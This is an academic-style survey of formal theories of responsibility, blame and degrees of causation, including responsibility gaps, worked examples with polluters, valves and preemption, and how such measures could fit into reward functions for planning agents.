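When nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. In the Montana example, the Legislature could have avoided the gap by passing the bill, since the Governor would then have been responsible for either result. The Board could have avoided it by recommending clemency. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the gap, which is called second-order responsibility. The same is true of A and B if they vote yes in the open vote, because if either had voted no, the proposal could have passed only with someone responsible for it.

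A second-order gap occurs when nobody is responsible for the first gap either, and so on for higher orders. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the program chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

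Shi proves that gaps can exist at any order, but that every game has an order beyond which it has none. If a game has N possible end points and the outcome was avoidable, there is no gap of order N − 1, because each increase in order removes at least one end point from the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that there is never a gap of order n when each of n agents acts only once, which is a much lower limit. In one of their examples, three factories each have 20 kilograms of pollutant, 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river, and the factories decide in the order A, B, C.

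| What happens | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | First |
| A does not dump, B does | B | Second |
| A dumps | A | Third |

If B and C both dump, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is the two of them together. Blaming groups is another way to close a responsibility gap, but Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility here because it singles out B.

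The factory example also shows a weakness of relying on counterfactual responsibility alone. If factory A dumps, that is enough to kill the fish, yet A has only third-order responsibility. Under Shi's definition, the first factory to dump is directly responsible for seeing to the death, so there is no responsibility gap. Higher-order responsibility also differs from responsibility for the outcome itself. In the voting example, A could have ensured by voting no that someone would be answerable for the proposal, but not that it would fail.

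### Elected dictatorships

A designer might prefer a procedure that has no gaps. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that someone is counterfactually responsible for every result, good or bad, exactly when the procedure is an "elected dictatorship". However such a procedure unfolds, it reaches a point where one agent alone can secure either result. The open vote is not an elected dictatorship because no such point occurs when A and B both vote yes.

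Avoiding diffusion leads to a similar restriction. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate diffusion with the US presidential veto. If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. They prove that when agents act in turn and know all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter is ever responsible.

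The theorem about gaps fails when there are three possible results, because an agent may be able to prevent each one without being able to guarantee any. It also requires someone to be responsible for good results as well as bad ones. Suppose two factories have 10 kilograms of pollutant each, and it takes 15 to kill the fish. Both are responsible if the fish die. If the first factory doesn't dump, the fish survive, but neither factory ever had the power to decide alone whether they lived or died.

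When information is hidden, an agent may have a winning move without knowing which one it is, as in matching pennies. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this requirement, an elected dictator who knows how to secure either result is sufficient to rule out responsibility gaps, but no longer necessary.

### Checking and designing a procedure

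A program given the full game tree can find Shi's gaps in time proportional to the tree's size. But the tree for 40 agents with two options each has more than a trillion end points. Jiang and Naumov therefore study procedures described by a compact logical formula, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. They consider responsibility only for bad outcomes.

| What the designer wants to check | Complexity |
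|---|---|
| At most one agent is responsible for each bad outcome | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| At least one agent is responsible | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
| Exactly one agent is responsible | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The number in each class is the number of alternating "for every" and "there is" quantifiers. Ruling out gaps involves three, because one has to check that for every series of actions that ends badly, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm for every choice by later agents. Allowing higher-order responsibility makes the check harder. Jiang and Naumov show that ruling out gaps up to order d is complete for level 2d + 1.

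Checking for exactly one responsible agent is easier than checking for at least one, because procedures with exactly one responsible agent have a simple structure. In these procedures, the first agent to move who can guarantee safety must settle the outcome with that move, since otherwise a later agent could become responsible too.

These are worst-case results, and small procedures are still easy to check. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers of large procedures cannot rely on trying out candidates until one passes, and have to build accountability in from the start.

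Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give an algorithm for assigning decisions to agents so that at least k of them are responsible for every harmful outcome, which they call k-oversight. It works when the designer has a full map of the possible states and moves and can choose who controls each decision. The algorithm first computes each state's distance from unavoidable harm, measured in wrong moves. If the starting state's distance is at least k, the algorithm gives all the states at distance 1 to one agent, those at distance 2 to another, and so on up to k. Harm can then occur only if all k agents make a wrong move. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the map, and if k-oversight is possible at all, k agents are enough.

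In one example, there are three lakes and six factories. Each factory in turn dumps one load into one of its two neighboring lakes, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. If one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can keep all the fish alive by sending each of its loads to a different lake, because the other agent can add at most two loads to any lake. Both are therefore responsible if any fish die, and one faulty agent cannot cause the harm alone.

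When k is 2 or more, this deliberately diffuses responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov value the diffusion as a safeguard. The earlier papers treat it as a defect because each agent may leave the work to the others, which also happens in teams of AI agents. The formal result guarantees that each agent can prevent the harm, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will try.

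## Which cases do the measures get wrong?

Three workers each control a valve, and a cellar floods if at least two of the valves are open. All three open their valves at the same moment, each certain that the other two will. None of them would have lost anything by leaving their valve shut. The formulas give four different figures for each worker.

- **Chockler and Halpern: 1/2.** If B's valve had been shut, the flood would have depended on A's valve. One change makes A decisive, so k is 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1). The degree of blame is also 1/2, because A was certain of the facts.
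- **Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: 0.** A thought the probability of a flood was 1 with A's valve open and 1 with it shut, so δ is 1 − 1 = 0.
- **Friedenberg and Halpern: 1/3.** With free coordination, any two workers could have kept the cellar dry, but one could not. A therefore adds 1 to the group's blame when joining second and 0 otherwise, and A joins second in a third of the orders.
- **Beckers: α.** Opening the valve did not make the flood more likely, but it made A certain to be a cause of it. The degree is 0 + α · (1 − 0), where α is the weight of causing the outcome.

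The 0 is the hardest of these figures to accept, because three people flooded a cellar for no reason and none of them counts as blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reply to Frankfurt's example, that nobody can be certain, helps only a little here. If A thinks that each of the others will open a valve with an independent probability p, A's own valve matters only when exactly one of them does, so A's degree of blameworthiness is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 if p is 0.5, 0.18 if p is 0.9 and 0.02 if p is 0.99. Once p is above 0.5, A becomes less blameworthy as p rises, that is, as A thinks the others more likely to open their valves.

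The 1/3 has a different weakness, which appears when the number of open valves needed for a flood changes:

| Open valves needed | Chockler and Halpern | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Friedenberg and Halpern | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | α |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | α |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 + α |

If a flood requires three open valves, each worker could have prevented it alone, so each has less of an excuse. The Shapley shares cannot reflect this because they always add up to 1, but they are not meant for comparing different cases, as Baier and colleagues say of theirs. Measuring how close a worker came to being decisive requires Chockler and Halpern's figure instead.

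### The same workers in turn

Now suppose the workers act in the order A, B, C, each sees the earlier moves, and the flood starts as soon as the second valve opens. All three still open their valves, so the cellar is already flooding when C opens the third.

Being certain that the others will open their valves is no longer enough to determine the figures, because they also depend on what B and C would have done if an earlier worker had held back. B and C might have opened their valves anyway, or each might have copied the previous worker. Each cell lists the figures for A, B and C.

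| Measure | Later workers open their valves anyway | Later workers copy the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Beckers | α, α, 0 | 1 + α, 1 + α, 0 |

If each later worker copies the one before, A and B can influence what happens next, so their degrees rise by 1 under both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure and Beckers's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure also gives A and B different degrees when there is less than full certainty. If later workers open their valves with a probability of 0.9 whatever they see, A's degree is still 0.18, but B's is only 0.1, because B's valve matters only if C leaves the last one shut.

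Chockler and Halpern's measure gives C 0 only if the model has a variable that records whether the flood had started before C's turn. Without that variable, C gets 1/2, as Billy does in the model that has only throws. The 1/2 for A and B in the first column also depends on the modeler ruling out the contingency in which B and C open their valves and the cellar stays dry. If the modeler allows that contingency, A and B each get 1.

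Friedenberg and Halpern's 1/3 for C is harder to explain. Their measure uses beliefs from before the first move, when A and C could still have agreed to leave their valves shut. C may deserve some blame for not making that agreement, but not for opening a valve in a cellar that was already flooding. Using C's beliefs at C's turn gives all three workers 0, because by then no group could have prevented the flood.

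### Two polluters

One firm dumps 90 units of a pollutant into a river and another dumps 20. The fish die if the total reaches 100. Either firm could have saved them by not dumping, so both get a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2, the same as Halpern's two companies when it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish. Neither measure reflects that the first firm dumped four and a half times as much as the second.

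Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They state that each person has a degree of 1/2, but their definition gives 1, since the porch would have held without either load. They suggest weighting the variables, so that the degree becomes

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

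where wt(X) is the weight of the act and W is the lightest set of other variables that makes the act decisive. This does not help here either. Both acts are already decisive, so W is empty and the formula again gives 1. Weights make a difference only when there is more than enough of a cause. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, the two people would get 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each.

A defender of the equal figures can reply that only necessity matters. Neither the 90 units nor the 20 would have caused harm alone. A voting example from Halpern supports this reply. One voter with 8 votes and another with 3 support Mr. B, and a voter with 10 votes opposes him. Mr. B wins 11–10, and Halpern thinks many people would find it reasonable to give both of his supporters a degree of 1.

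This reply makes the figures depend on who owns the waste. Suppose the larger firm splits into nine companies that dump 10 units each, so the river contains the same waste as before. None of the nine could have saved the fish alone, because the total would still have been 100. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while the smaller firm keeps its degree of 1. The Shapley shares also change, because any two of the new companies could have saved the fish, as the smaller firm still could alone. The smaller firm therefore adds something only if it joins first or second out of ten, so its share falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the nine companies together have 4/5.

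Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, propose a measure that avoids this. They look at every set of actual acts that was sufficient for the outcome and count the sets in which a given agent's act was critical, meaning that the rest of the set would not have been sufficient. If c(i) is this count for agent i, the agent's causal contribution is

β(i) = c(i) / Σ c(j),

where the sum runs over all the agents. To handle quantities, they treat each equal portion as a separate act and add up the results for each agent. The largest portion that divides 90, 20 and 100 is 10 units, so the larger firm performs nine acts and the smaller firm two. Any ten of these eleven acts are sufficient to kill the fish. Each act therefore contributes 1/11, and the firms' contributions are 9/11 and 2/11.

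For a single pollutant, this method always divides the contribution in proportion to the amounts. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, one firm dumps 2 liters of a toxin, another dumps half a liter, and 1 liter is enough to kill the fish. The smaller firm could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by dumping nothing, but its contribution is 1/5. Braham and van Hees accept this result because the half liter would have been decisive if the other firm had also dumped only half a liter. But the threshold has no effect on the shares, so a firm whose waste was needed can get the same share as one whose waste was superfluous.

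Some of the disagreement comes from missing information about the firms' options. In a case Halpern takes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, one firm discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first firm could only discharge 15 units or none, the second firm's 13 units are not a cause. If the first firm could have discharged any amount, the 13 units are a cause, because the injury would have depended on them if the first firm had discharged 4 units.

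Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can use such information to distinguish the two polluters. Suppose each firm knew how much the other would dump and could choose any whole number of units. Either could have saved the fish by dumping 11 fewer units, which is about an eighth of the larger firm's waste but more than half of the smaller firm's. Suppose also that stopping completely would have cost either firm 100, that smaller cuts would have cost proportionally less, and that N is 200. The degree of blameworthiness is then 0.94 for the larger firm and 0.73 for the smaller, because the cut would have cost the larger firm less. If cutting 11 units would have cost both firms the same, their degrees would be equal again.

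### Preemption

Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Halpern uses this example, also from Wright, to show a problem with the NESS test. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to form a sufficient set, since someone who drinks poisoned tea dies, whether from the poison or from something else first. Claire would then be a cause of the death. Wright adds the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, but Halpern argues that the original set is sufficient without it.

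Braham and van Hees's measure has the same problem. If the only acts are Claire's poisoning and David's shot, each is sufficient alone and each contributes 1/2. The remedy is to add a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect and to trace causes step by step, as Beckers does. Chockler and Halpern's formula also gives Claire a degree of 0 once the model includes this variable.

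Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure fails in another way if David knew about the poison. He was certain that Pamela would die whether or not he shot her, so his degree of blameworthiness for her death is 0. Claire, who knew nothing about David, has a degree of 1. A defender can describe the outcome more precisely, as Pamela dying within the next minute. David's degree is then 1 and Claire's is 0, because her poison needs longer. But a court would usually want to know who is to blame for the death, not for its timing.

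Not everyone agrees that a preempted agent should get 0. Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible for the broken bottle, even though Suzy's rock arrived first. People may be judging the attempt here rather than the result.

### Omissions

If an omission counts as a cause whenever acting would have prevented the harm, far too many omissions count as causes. When none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a patient, and one of them had been assigned to the patient but forgot, Chockler and Halpern's original formula gives every doctor a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/100, so neither measure distinguishes the assigned doctor from the other 99.

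Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure does better here because it uses agents' beliefs. Suppose the other 99 doctors were 99 percent sure that the assigned doctor would treat the patient. Each of them then has a degree of blameworthiness of only 0.01 for the continued illness. The assigned doctor should have known that nobody else would step in, and has a degree of 1 relative to that belief. If all 100 knew that the patient had been forgotten and any of them could have helped without giving anything up, all 100 have a degree of 1. This result is reasonable if anyone who can easily help must do so, but not if the duty belongs to the assigned doctor.

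The measures can also assign undeserved credit for omissions. In another of Halpern's examples, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, and Tuesday's doctor does not give him a second dose, which would be lethal. Without an ordering of worlds by normality, this omission is a but-for cause of Billy's being alive on Wednesday and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the modeler adds that doctors do not normally give a lethal second dose, the degree falls to 0.

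The ordering can also account for a legal distinction. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it, the law typically counts Anne's act as a cause of the fire when Bob was careless, but not when he was malicious. Halpern reports that a causal model can reproduce this difference by treating Bob's malice as abnormal.

However, accounting for normality does not correct every case. Braham and van Hees describe soldiers who must obey the highest-ranking officer who gives an order. A junior officer orders them to execute a prisoner of war, and a senior officer stands by in silence. The order and the silence were both necessary, so their measure gives each officer a causal contribution of 1/2. Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives both officers a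 degree of 1. An ordering that treats the silence as normal would make the result worse by lowering the senior officer's degree to 0. Braham and van Hees conclude that their measure is useful for comparing people only if those people's acts are equally culpable, or if responsibility means only causal contribution.

### Frankfurt cases

In a Frankfurt case, an agent acts freely but could not have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's examples, the agent usually could not have avoided the act itself. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones poisons Smith, but Black was ready to make Jones shoot Smith if he did not, so Jones could have chosen a different act but not a different outcome.

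The figure of 0 for Jones assumes that he knows about Black. Beckers points out that Jones does not, and that he thinks Smith's death depends entirely on the poison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure therefore gives him a degree of 1 relative to his own beliefs. This resolves the problem in the usual version of the story, but not if Jones has found out about Black and poisons Smith anyway.

Measures based on causal models do not depend on what Jones knows, but they do depend on which contingencies the modeler allows. Let JP be 1 if Jones poisons Smith, BM be 1 if Black manipulates Jones, JS be 1 if Jones shoots, and SD be 1 if Smith dies. Beckers's equations are

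BM = 1 − JP, JS = BM, SD = max(JP, JS).

In the actual case, Black does nothing. If BM stays at 0, Smith dies only if Jones poisons him, so Chockler and Halpern's formula counts no changes and gives Jones a degree of 1. But this contingency has Black doing nothing even when Jones does not use the poison, and in the story Black never fails to act in that situation. A modeler who bars contingencies that contradict the story, as with Billy's perfect aim, has to bar this one too. Suzy still had a degree of 1/2 after that step because Billy might not have thrown. Jones has no comparable contingency left, so his degree falls to 0.

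Halpern's later rule gives a better result. A world without poisoning or manipulation is at least as normal as the actual one, so the rule allows the contingency and Jones keeps his degree of 1.

Group measures have trouble with Black instead. If everyone knows the facts, neither man could have saved Smith alone, but together they could have. The Shapley value therefore gives each of them 1/2, although Black only watched. A defender could say that Black deserves blame because he had made sure Smith would die, but that would be blaming him for a plan he never carried out.

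### The dispute over degrees of causation

The larger polluter seems to be more of a cause of the fish's death than the smaller one, but philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, reports that Carolina Sartorio considers degrees of causation an illusion that needs to be explained away. Sartorio also points out that most current theories treat causation as all or nothing. Demirtas replies that this shows very little, because a belief is either justified or not, yet one belief can be better justified than another. Similarly, two things can both be causes but to different extents.

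Demirtas then argues that each of the main kinds of theory leaves room for degrees:

- **Transfer of energy or force:** Three people carry a heavy table, and the strongest holds one whole side. That person contributes more because more energy comes from them.
- **Counterfactual dependence:** Suzy and Billy pick 1,000 apples, of which Suzy picks 600. More of the result depends on her.
- **Raising probability:** A driver with slightly outdated glasses crashes in a rainstorm. The storm contributed more because it raised the probability of a crash more.

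The measures disagree about the two polluters. If pollutant is treated like energy, the larger firm contributed more to the fish's death. On counterfactual dependence, the firms contributed equally, because the death depended entirely on each of them and can't be divided into portions as the apples can. They also contributed equally on the probability measure, since each firm raised the probability of the death from 0 to 1, given what the other dumped. Demirtas acknowledges the difficulty with indivisible outcomes such as a death, and defends only the claim that contribution comes in degrees, not a particular way to measure it.

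Sara Bernstein also accepts degrees of causation, and Demirtas cites her for a suggestion similar to the one about energy. When people carry a table together, a physical quantity gives "more of a cause" a clear meaning. But a doctor who forgets a patient transfers no energy to the illness, and the silent officer transfers none to the execution. Anyone who measures causation this way must either deny that omissions are causes or use a second measure for them.

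According to Demirtas, Alex Kaiserman denies that causation itself has degrees but accepts degrees of causal contribution. This avoids the idea that a death could be more caused or less caused, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore calls "bizarre". The natural objection is that this only moves the problem, because we still need to know what there is more of when a contribution is larger.

Braham and van Hees have the most definite answer to that question. They agree that a specific contribution is all or nothing, because an act either was or was not a necessary part of a particular sufficient set. But one act can be a necessary part of more sets than another, and they use the number of sets to measure its overall contribution. For example, a committee adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do. All five vote for it. Member 1's vote is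 a necessary part of 11 sufficient sets, and each of the other votes is a necessary part of 3. Dividing by the total of 23 gives a contribution of 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each of the others.

The choice of which sets to count greatly affects the result. Many writers on the NESS test count only minimal sets, in which every act is necessary. Member 1 then belongs to one set and each of the others to three, so member 1's contribution is 1/13 and each of the others' is 3/13. Braham and van Hees reject this method because member 1 can do alone what the others can do only together.

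A skeptic can object that Braham and van Hees count the ways member 1's vote could have mattered, not how much it did. The committee adopted the proposal only once, and most of the 11 sets are subsets of the same five votes. Braham and van Hees can reply that all the votes in these sets were actually cast, so the number describes the actual case. That makes the number objective but does not prove that it measures an amount of causation.

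They also warn against using probability to define causes, citing an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone plants bombs on two planes, but only the first explodes, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". The second bomb raised the probability of that headline but did not cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would still count planting the second bomb. This is acceptable only because they do not present it as a measure of causation.

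In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) ask this about their own five-author paper. If each of them wrote something that nobody else would have written, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all five a degree of responsibility of 1 for the paper as it stands, whether they wrote a page or most of the text.

Most of the measures would still make sense if Sartorio is right that causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern measure how far an act was from being decisive, and Friedenberg and Halpern divide blame according to what groups could have prevented. Sartorio's conclusion would mainly undermine Braham and van Hees's measure, along with any claim that the larger polluter deserves more blame because it was more of a cause.

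### Missing facts and conflicting principles

Adding a relevant fact that the original model left out can correct its result. In these cases, the relevant facts were whether the flood had started before C's turn, whether Pamela was still alive when the poison took effect, how much each defendant could have discharged, and what Jones knew about Black. A model can represent duties and expectations, such as a doctor's assignment to a patient, through an ordering of worlds or through the agents' beliefs. People may disagree about these inputs, but they can debate them separately from the formula.

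Other disagreements remain when everyone accepts the same facts. In the case of the three workers who act at once, each worker correctly believed that their own valve made no difference, but together they could easily have prevented the flood. Two plausible principles conflict here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure follows the principle that people are not blameworthy for a harm if they correctly believed that they could not affect it. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure follows the principle that if a group is fully blameworthy, at least one of its members is blameworthy to some degree.

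The polluters lead to a similar conflict. Suppose eleven firms dump 10 units each, and the fish die at 100. The firms are interchangeable, so if the shares add up to 1, each has 1/11. Now nine of the firms merge into one and the other two merge into another, and each new firm dumps as much as its members did before. If a merger should not change anyone's total share, the new firms have 9/11 and 2/11. But either new firm could save the fish by not dumping, so if agents with equal power to prevent a harm should have equal shares, each has 1/2. No rule that divides all the responsibility can satisfy both requirements, even with more information about the river.

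The Jones case creates a third conflict if Jones knows about Black. Poisoning Smith does not change whether Smith dies, but it makes Jones the one who kills him. Beckers holds an agent responsible for choosing to cause an outcome that was going to happen anyway, and cites the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who do the same. Jones's degree is then exactly α under Beckers's measure and 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Choosing a value for α means deciding how bad it is to cause a harm one could not have prevented.

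## Can a Markov decision process represent an agent's own causal contribution?

The hard cases all came with a causal model or a game tree, but software that plans over many steps usually has only a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP's transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. They do not determine what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently, and several of the measures depend on that counterfactual.

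### Two causal models with the same probabilities

An ambulance can take the north road (action a) or the south road (action b), and the patient dies with probability 1/2 on either road. Two different situations fit these probabilities. In one, a storm has flooded both roads or neither, with equal probability, so the patient's fate is the same on either road. In the other, a tree has fallen across one of the two roads, each equally likely, so the patient would die on one road and survive on the other.

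Let A be 1 for the north road and 0 for the south road, and let D be 1 if the patient dies. The exogenous variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The equation for the storm is

D = U,

and the equation for the tree is

D = 1 − |A − U|.

Under both equations, each road leads to death with probability 1/2, so the MDP is the same. Suppose the ambulance goes north and the patient dies, so U is 1. If there was a storm, the patient would also have died on the south road, so the choice of road is not a cause. If there was a fallen tree, the patient would have lived on the south road, so the choice is a but-for cause.

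| Measure for going north | Storm | Fallen tree |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility after the death | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of blame before the trip | 0 | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |

The same transition probabilities go with different degrees of responsibility and blame, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can compute either one. The degree of blameworthiness needs only the two probabilities of death. (If the modeler adds a variable for each road, the storm figure for responsibility rises to 1/2, because opening the south road would make the choice decisive. The figure for the tree is still 1.)

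More generally, suppose the north road leads to death with probability p and the south road with probability r. In a model with only these variables, the degree of blame for going north is the probability that the patient would die on the north road but not on the south road. This probability can be anything from max(0, p − r) to min(p, 1 − r), depending on the causal model. The degree of blameworthiness equals the lower limit if the south road costs no more than the north road.

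*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rate is 80 percent under either treatment, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it, and the probability of this is 0.1. The recovery rates alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.2.

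Richens and colleagues define harm as the utility a person loses compared with a default action, here no treatment. They then subtract λ times this harm from the agent's utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to causing harm. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 has an expected score of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.7. Computing these scores requires a causal model as well as the recovery rates.

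A designer could put the missing information into the MDP by splitting the patient's death into two states, one for deaths that the other road would have avoided and one for deaths that would have happened anyway. These states would have probabilities of 0 and 1/2 respectively for the storm, and 1/2 and 0 for the tree. These probabilities are hard to estimate because each trip shows what happened on only one road. Someone could inspect the other road afterwards, but nobody can find out how the same patient would have responded to the other treatment.

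### Assumptions that select a causal model

An MDP is usually compatible with far more than two causal models. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes these models with a hidden variable. Each value of the variable fixes the next state for every combination of state and action, so with 10 states and 4 actions it has 10⁴⁰ values. Any probability distribution over these values that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities gives a compatible causal model.

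Lally and colleagues compute the lowest and highest probability that any compatible model gives to a counterfactual transition. Without further assumptions, these limits are often too wide to be useful. In one of their examples, a transition has an ordinary probability of 0.6, but its counterfactual probability after an observation elsewhere in the process can be anything from 0 to 1.

Many researchers avoid this by assuming a Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each next state's probability and picks the state with the highest result, using the same noise for every action. Such models are counterfactually stable, meaning that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. In the example, the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable because the next state in question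 could have occurred in the observed case but did not, and its failure to occur should not make it more likely in the counterfactual case. They add an assumption that rules this out, and the two assumptions together give exactly 0.6.

Counterfactual stability also gives an answer in the ambulance case, but an unsatisfactory one. Because both roads are equally dangerous, stability implies that taking the other road can't change the outcome, so the driver's degree of responsibility is 0 even if a fallen tree blocked only one road. With two actions and two outcomes, stability always reduces the degree of blame to its lower limit, max(0, p − r). It would also imply that treatment 2 never kills anyone who would have survived untreated.

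Transition probabilities estimated from limited data may be uncertain. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the limits to cover this uncertainty. They then search for the smallest set of changes to an agent's actions that would have achieved a better result under every model they allow. This search resembles Chockler and Halpern's search for the fewest changes, but it changes only actions and keeps the assumptions about counterfactuals.

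Developers of software agents can sometimes rerun a failed case instead of relying on assumptions. *AUDITA* (2026) builds a causal model from the messages agents sent and the required messages they failed to send, such as an order to halt. It computes Chockler and Halpern's degrees from this model but reports them only after rerunning the case. Rerunning a simulation with the same random numbers is less conclusive. If the program compares a single random number with the risk on each road, it has the storm model built in, perhaps only because that was easier to program.

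### Charging an agent for each step

The degree of blameworthiness avoids having to choose among causal models, but it is still hard to apply to a plan with many steps. Suppose an agent takes ten shortcuts in a row, each with a 0.1 risk of a harm that ends the run, when a safe detour is available each time. Always taking the detour would carry no risk, so the whole policy adds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 to the probability of harm.

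One way to charge the agent for each shortcut is to take its later shortcuts as given. At step t, taking the shortcut leads to harm with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹¹⁻ᵗ, and taking the detour leads to harm with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵗ. The charge is the difference, 0.1 · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵗ. The agent reaches step t with a probability of 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected charge is

0.9ᵗ⁻¹ · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵗ = 0.1 · 0.9⁹ = 0.0387

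at every step. The ten expected charges add up to 0.387, well below the risk that the agent created.

The other way is to assume safe conduct after each shortcut. The charge is then 0.1 each time, and the expected total is

0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.

The first method gives too little because each shortcut partly excuses the others. A shortcut makes a difference only if none of the others would have caused the harm, and 0.387 is the probability that exactly one of ten independent hazards would strike. The total can even fall when the agent takes more shortcuts:

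| Shortcuts | Risk added by the whole policy | Total charge, later shortcuts taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.387 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.029 |

The second method also works for other MDPs. Let h(s) be the lowest probability of harm that the agent can achieve from state s, with a value of 1 once the harm has happened. The charge for action a is the expected increase in h:

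c(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · h(s′) − h(s).

With a single agent and known probabilities, c is the same as Heitzig and Hiller's guaranteed-likelihood measure. Adding up the charges over a run cancels the intermediate values of h on average, leaving an expected total equal to the policy's probability of harm minus h at the start. This starting value is the same for every policy, so an agent penalized by these charges ranks policies just as it would if it received a single penalty of 1 for the harm.

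The total penalty matches the risk of harm only when averaged over many runs. An agent whose first shortcut ends in harm accumulates a penalty of 0.1, while one that takes all ten without harm accumulates 1, so the total can't be used to judge what happened in a particular run. Discounting also breaks the match. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total is 0.462, although the risk of harm is still 0.651.

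Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's allowance for cost causes another mismatch, because the combined cost of many detours can excuse an agent more than the cost of any one of them. Suppose each detour has a cost of 10 and N is 400. Avoiding all ten shortcuts would have a cost of 100, so the whole policy's degree of blameworthiness is 0.651 · (400 − 100)/400 = 0.488. If each shortcut has its own charge, each charge is reduced for the cost of only one detour, and the expected total is 0.651 · (400 − 10)/400 = 0.635.

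### What fits into a reward function

Once the designer has chosen a causal model and decided what conduct to assume after each action, the expected penalty for an action in a given state is a fixed number that the designer can subtract from the reward R(s, a). This does not work for a penalty that depends on what the agent actually does later, because that penalty changes with the agent's policy.

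Other measures fit only if the state contains more information. Hiller and colleagues' modified product, for example, adds less for a new choice when the agent's responsibility is already high, so the state must include the running total. The degree of responsibility for a finished run may depend on everything that happened in it, and with 10 states and 4 actions there are about 10 million billion possible ten-step histories. Nashed and colleagues note that the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of facts each state records, so designers have to leave some facts out.

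| Measure | What a reward function would need |
|---|---|
| Blameworthiness for one choice | Assumed later conduct and the costs of the alternatives |
| Degree of blame for one choice | Assumed later conduct and a causal model |
| Modified product over several choices | A charge for each choice, and the running total in the state |
| Degree of responsibility for a finished run | A causal model, and the history and any relevant hidden facts in the state |
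| Blameworthiness of a whole policy, with an allowance for cost | Generally impossible, because the formula multiplies risk by cost |
| Upper limit on expected responsibility | Impossible except in trivial cases |
| Share of a group's blame | The policies that other agents could have followed |

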